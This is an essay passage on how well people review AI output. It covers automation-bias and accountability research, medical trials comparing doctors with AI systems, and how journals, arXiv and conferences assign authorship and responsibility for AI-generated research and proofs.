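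de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline for how long a review should take or how many applications deserve approval. Police officers who know that a judge will look at an application may not submit a weak one. If so, the approval rate would be high because review works.

Two other findings are harder to explain away. The length of an application did not meaningfully correlate with how long the judge spent on it, even though longer documents take longer to read. And when the researchers read a random sample of approved warrants, they found cases in which review had clearly failed. Judges also spent a median of nearly seven minutes on denials, more than twice as long as on approvals. This fits the researchers' impression that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong.

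Judging AI review fairly requires comparing it with how people review human work. In a 1985 study, observers timed 84 American warrant proceedings, and the median length was two minutes and 12 seconds. If an official spends three minutes on an AI recommendation, the AI may not be the reason the review was so short.

### What helps people catch more

Liability gives people a reason to check, but the record of lawyers filing invented cases cannot show how much difference it makes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this more directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). In their earlier work with a simulated flight task, people without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while people whose aid failed to report the events responded to only 59%. In the 2000 experiment, they told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall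 performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants were less likely to miss what the aid had missed and to follow it when it was wrong. Making people answer for something else, such as their response time, did not have this benefit.

This supports the signature view's claim about incentives, but only for people who are held accountable for being right. The Polish counsellors were held accountable for disagreeing, which gave them a reason to agree. In a 1999 review of the wider research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock similarly concluded that people think more even-handedly when they know in advance that they will have to justify their judgement to someone whose opinion they don't know. When people know that person's opinion, they tend to go along with it. A manager who wants honest reviews should therefore hide the answer they hope for, and tell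 reviewers before they start that someone will check the accuracy of their reviews.

In another experiment in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews made as many errors of this kind as people working alone. Training participants about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. The EDPS also recommends training, along with showing reviewers how confident the system is. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points. Training clearly isn't enough, although the doctors might have lost more without it, since the trial had no untrained group.

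Another idea is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). With these designs, people relied less on wrong AI answers than when they saw the answer and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. In medicine, the order may matter less. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources.

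Judging first also shows whether a reviewer agrees with the system or is just deferring to it. If they wrote "refuse" before the system recommended refusal, their agreement is evidence that refusal is right. But the reviewer has to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the reason for using AI. An organisation could reduce this work by asking for a prior judgement in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random.

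Planted errors can improve attention as well as measure it. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback made people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. Planting errors in documents is harder. The same image of a gun can be added to any bag, but a convincing error in a contract has to fit that contract, and someone has to remove it before the client signs.

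A simpler approach is to give people fewer things to review. The testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds over a session, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue". Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or had turned off permission checks. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than discovered errors, but a programmer who reads one plan properly may still have more influence on the result than one who clicks "approve" fifty times.

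### When evidence makes people too trusting

Showing reviewers the evidence behind a claim has mixed results, because it can make them more willing to believe the claim whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians rated whether the sources cited with an answer supported it. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

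Part of this gap may exist because physicians who already found an answer convincing rated its sources more generously. A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoids this problem by randomly assigning explanations. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. It still fell by 9.1 points when the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, so, as *AI Consilium* notes, the explanations did not remove the harm.

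Explanations work better when they make errors easier to see. In a 2023 series of experiments with maze puzzles, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This fits the observation in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check.

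Like the physicians' citations, a bare case citation after a sentence looks reassuring but takes a lawyer several minutes to verify. If the drafting tool instead shows the paragraph of the judgment that it relies on, fetched from an official database, the lawyer can compare that paragraph with the sentence in seconds, so a level 3 check takes little longer than a level 2 reading. This works only if the paragraph really comes from the database, because a model that can invent a case can also invent a quotation from it.

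### When the AI system is more accurate than its reviewer

Catching more errors improves the result if the reviewer rejects only errors. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will also reject good answers, and may make the result worse overall.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI system, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI system was more accurate.

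Medical trials since then have mostly fitted this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial of treatment decisions, GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett's trial in 2026 also found that doctors using an AI system had no clear advantage over the system alone, whether they consulted it before or after assessing the case themselves.

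The gap has widened with newer systems. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%.

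Suppose a doctor reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 of those typical cases. The system gets 80 right, and the doctor would get only 47 right alone, so correcting eight of the system's 20 errors would be a real achievement for her. But if she also overrules one in ten of the correct diagnoses, she spoils eight, and the total is still 80, the same as without her. If she overrules one in five, she spoils 16 and the total falls to 72.

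A doctor reviewing a diagnosis also has a harder job than a programmer approving commands, because a doctor who rejects a diagnosis has to find a better one. The programmer only has to say no, and a needless refusal usually wastes some time at worst.

This doesn't mean that the doctor should approve everything. Simulated cases contain only what was written into them, whereas a real patient may mention a new symptom on the way out or have somebody else's blood test in their file. In those cases the doctor knows something that the system does not, so her lower average accuracy is a poor guide to who is right. But a good system may make her less likely to check. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes an experiment with 181 recruiters in which those with a high-quality AI system put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

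One way to use both the doctor and the system is to have the doctor diagnose the patient first and send only the cases where they disagree to a specialist. With accuracies of 80% and 47%, they would disagree in at least 33 of every 100 cases. This saves the specialist up to two thirds of the work, but the specialist would not see cases where the doctor and the system made the same mistake.

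## Whether someone can own work they could not have done

A doctor who reviews a system more accurate than she is will sometimes approve a diagnosis she could not have reached herself. People disagree about whether such work can be hers. North Carolina's engineering board expects engineers to be able to reproduce an AI system's output without AI. Some people would require only that the signer follow every step, and others think it is enough that she can check the work and answer for it.

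The stricter side can point to problems that arise after the reviewer signs. Suppose an analyst signs an AI system's forecast of a hospital's admissions. She has tested the model against ten years of past data but cannot explain how it works. When a new clinic opens next door, she cannot tell whether the forecast still holds. Someone who could have built the model would know which assumption had failed.

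The looser side can reply that people have always signed work they could not have done themselves. A cardiologist may co-author a paper whose statistics she could not have done, and nobody thinks she is cheating. Research is a good test of the dispute because it has explicit authorship rules and AI systems now produce results that experts had failed to reach for decades.

### Authors who did not have the idea

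Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
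- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The cardiologist can meet these conditions without understanding all the statistics, if she knows which co-author is responsible for them and trusts that person's integrity. This works only because a statistician can answer for that part. If an AI system did the statistics, she has no such colleague, so she must be able to check them herself or find somebody who can.

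ICMJE excludes chatbots as authors, however much they contribute, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, but its four conditions for authorship still apply, and they leave a gap.

An AI system could pick a question about public hospital data, design the analysis, run it and draft the paper. A researcher could then spend a week checking every number against the data, approve the paper and agree to answer for it. She would meet the last three conditions but perhaps not the first. She could argue that her checking was a form of analysis or interpretation, which is plausible if she decided what the results meant and less so if she only agreed with the system. General supervision of a research group does not earn authorship, so supervising an AI system presumably doesn't either. If she fails the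 first condition, the paper has no author, even though she is responsible for it.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, avoids this gap by tying authorship to accountability. Under ICLR's policy, a paper needs a human author even if a language model produced all the research, and the model's falsehoods count as the author's breach of ethics. This makes clear whom to ask about a mistake. But hiring committees still read a list of papers as a list of achievements, even though under this rule the author may not have done the research.

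### What arXiv and the conferences punish

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists commonly post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Its rules make every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output (FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

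That standard mostly catches review at levels 0 and 1. An author who deletes the leftover note and looks up each reference avoids the ban, even if they don't understand the paper's main argument. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

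Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, as a stopgap, arXiv tightened its submission limit to two new papers per author each month. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

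Conferences have gone further. ICLR (2026) rejected every paper with confirmed invented references, after at least three people had looked at each flagged paper. In effect, the organisers did the level 3 check that the authors had skipped. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires each paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. ICLR will also keep publishing authors' names on rejected papers, which gives authors a reason not to submit work they would be embarrassed to defend.

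NeurIPS, another large AI conference, regulated the writing itself in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write most of the paper themselves. Relying on AI-detection software, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4% of submissions) and asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. This rule allows someone to take every idea from an AI system and write it up by hand, but someone who had the ideas and let the system write them up could face rejection. That makes some sense for essays, where finding the words is often part of working out the argument, but it would be strange for mathematics.

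### The spanning-tree paper

On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If cables between three villages would cost 3, 4 and 5, the cheapest network uses the first two and costs 7. Linear time means that doubling the size of the network doubles the work of finding the tree.

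An algorithm that makes random choices could already do this. The best one without random choices was slower by a factor that grows with the network but stays below five for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm therefore matters mainly for theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that closing the gap had been a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it.

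Aaronson quotes the three authors' statement that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. This is a level 3 check followed by some of level 4's revision, but without that level's direction from the start.

How far the paper is theirs depends on which of the four questions about attribution one asks:

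- Liability hardly arises, since a flawed proof about spanning trees is unlikely to cost anybody money.
- They are plainly accountable. They put their names to the paper and checked it, and other researchers can ask them to explain any step.
- Their ownership is partial. Their names are on the paper, and they probably hold copyright in the wording they wrote. Nobody can hold copyright in the algorithm, but that would be just as true if they had invented it.
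- The judgement behind the paper is divided. By their own account, the model supplied the main ideas, while they decided that the proof was sound, how to present it and that it should go out.

They deserve credit for the checking and the exposition, but not for the discovery, which they did not claim.

The case also shows that the demand that people be able to produce the work themselves is ambiguous. The three authors may never have found this algorithm unaided, but having verified and simplified the proof, they can presumably now go through it on a whiteboard without AI. If reproducing a result means being able to do that, they meet the demand. This ability seems the better test for accountability, because a reader who finds a problem needs someone who understands the proof now much more than someone who might have discovered it. Who found the algorithm matters much more for credit.

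### Quick to check, or as hard to check as to make

In some work, finding the answer is enormously harder than checking it. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). From the rates of change of such a map, one can calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Here it is

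1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1

at every point. Another polynomial map undoes this one, by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map will undo the original.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. To check it, one calculates the determinant and then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means the map has no inverse. A student who knows some calculus could do this and then vouch for the counterexample as reliably as Tao could, but would have no claim to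 have discovered it.

Other work is nearly as hard to check as to make. Anyone can confirm that the 80 papers cited in an AI-drafted literature review exist and that it describes them accurately. But a reviewer who wants to confirm that it omits nothing important has to search the literature and judge what matters, which is most of the work of writing the review.

This makes the dispute smaller than it looks. When checking takes as much skill as making, a person who can properly check the work could probably have produced it, given more time, so both sides would accept much the same reviewers. They disagree about work like the counterexample, which takes less skill to check than to find. There the looser standard seems safe as long as the check covers everything that people will rely on. The spanning-tree proof falls between these cases, because verifying it required experts, but many experts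 who could have verified such a proof had failed to find one.

### What a computer-checked proof changes

Even experts make mistakes when they check proofs. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about a proposed solution to a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed ten years earlier, but the solution turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a small program can check that each step follows from the rules. According to Aaronson, AI-generated proofs of major results routinely come with Lean files, which certify them to a much higher standard than journals normally demand.

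With such a proof, correctness no longer depends on the reviewer's skill or attention, so someone could release it at level 0 and still be right. But a person has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, a theorem that a spanning-tree algorithm runs in linear time needs a definition of one step. If that definition counts sorting a whole list of edge weights as a single step, the theorem may be true, but it concerns a much easier problem.

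The program catches only some mistakes in the statement. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which implies that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the similar-looking determinant. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the two quantities are identical. A formal statement that did not exclude this case would be false, so no proof of it could pass the check. But the program would accept a valid proof of a statement that is too weak, so the reviewer has to notice that it is not the promised theorem.

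People also have to decide which statements are worth proving. In November 2026, an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Ambainis had posed 17 years earlier. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, they posed it because they could show that it would rule out a class of dramatic quantum speed-ups. Some of the judgement behind the result therefore came from people who did not produce the proof.

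A certificate doesn't help anyone understand the proof either. It is enough for an engineer who only needs the theorem to be true, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the method would work on another problem needs an explanation, and someone who signed the paper without following it can't give one. As computers take over the checking, the more valuable part of a human author's job may become simplifying and clarifying the proof, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did.

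A certificate also does not show that the ideas are new. A model may have taken the central trick from an obscure paper without citing it, so the human authors still have to search the literature for it.

### A record of how the author directed the AI

*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, acknowledges that two OpenAI models helped to develop some of the proofs and draft the text. "Helped" could mean that a model supplied the decisive idea or only filled in routine steps. Loi wants authors to publish a much more detailed record, consisting of a declaration of AI use, a guide to navigating the record, an account of the documentation, records of the process, and records of how the paper developed. His own record shows which AI draft went into which revision and what constraints he had set beforehand.

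For the spanning-tree paper, such a record could show what "minimal human intellectual intervention" meant. The description is accurate if the prompts only asked the model to solve the problem, but it understates the authors' contribution if a prompt named the technique that eventually worked.

Loi expects authors to under-report AI help most where the work matters most, because disclosure stays attached to a paper permanently and can hurt its reception. They can under-report without lying, by calling extensive help "minimal", forgetting how much the AI contributed to the early exploration, or comparing themselves with someone who accepted everything the model wrote. Reviewers cannot detect what an author leaves out.

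The spanning-tree paper is an exception to his prediction, since it had an important result and gave the AI most of the credit. But one candid paper doesn't refute the prediction, because authors who hide such help go unnoticed.

Few readers will work through a full record with hundreds of pages of prompts, and an author can tidy it before publication. AI models drafted Loi's record under his direction, so a sceptic would want to know how closely he checked that too. The main problem is that a record shows what an author typed, which is useful for assigning credit but is weak evidence of what they understand. An hour of seminar questions, answered without AI, would test that understanding better.
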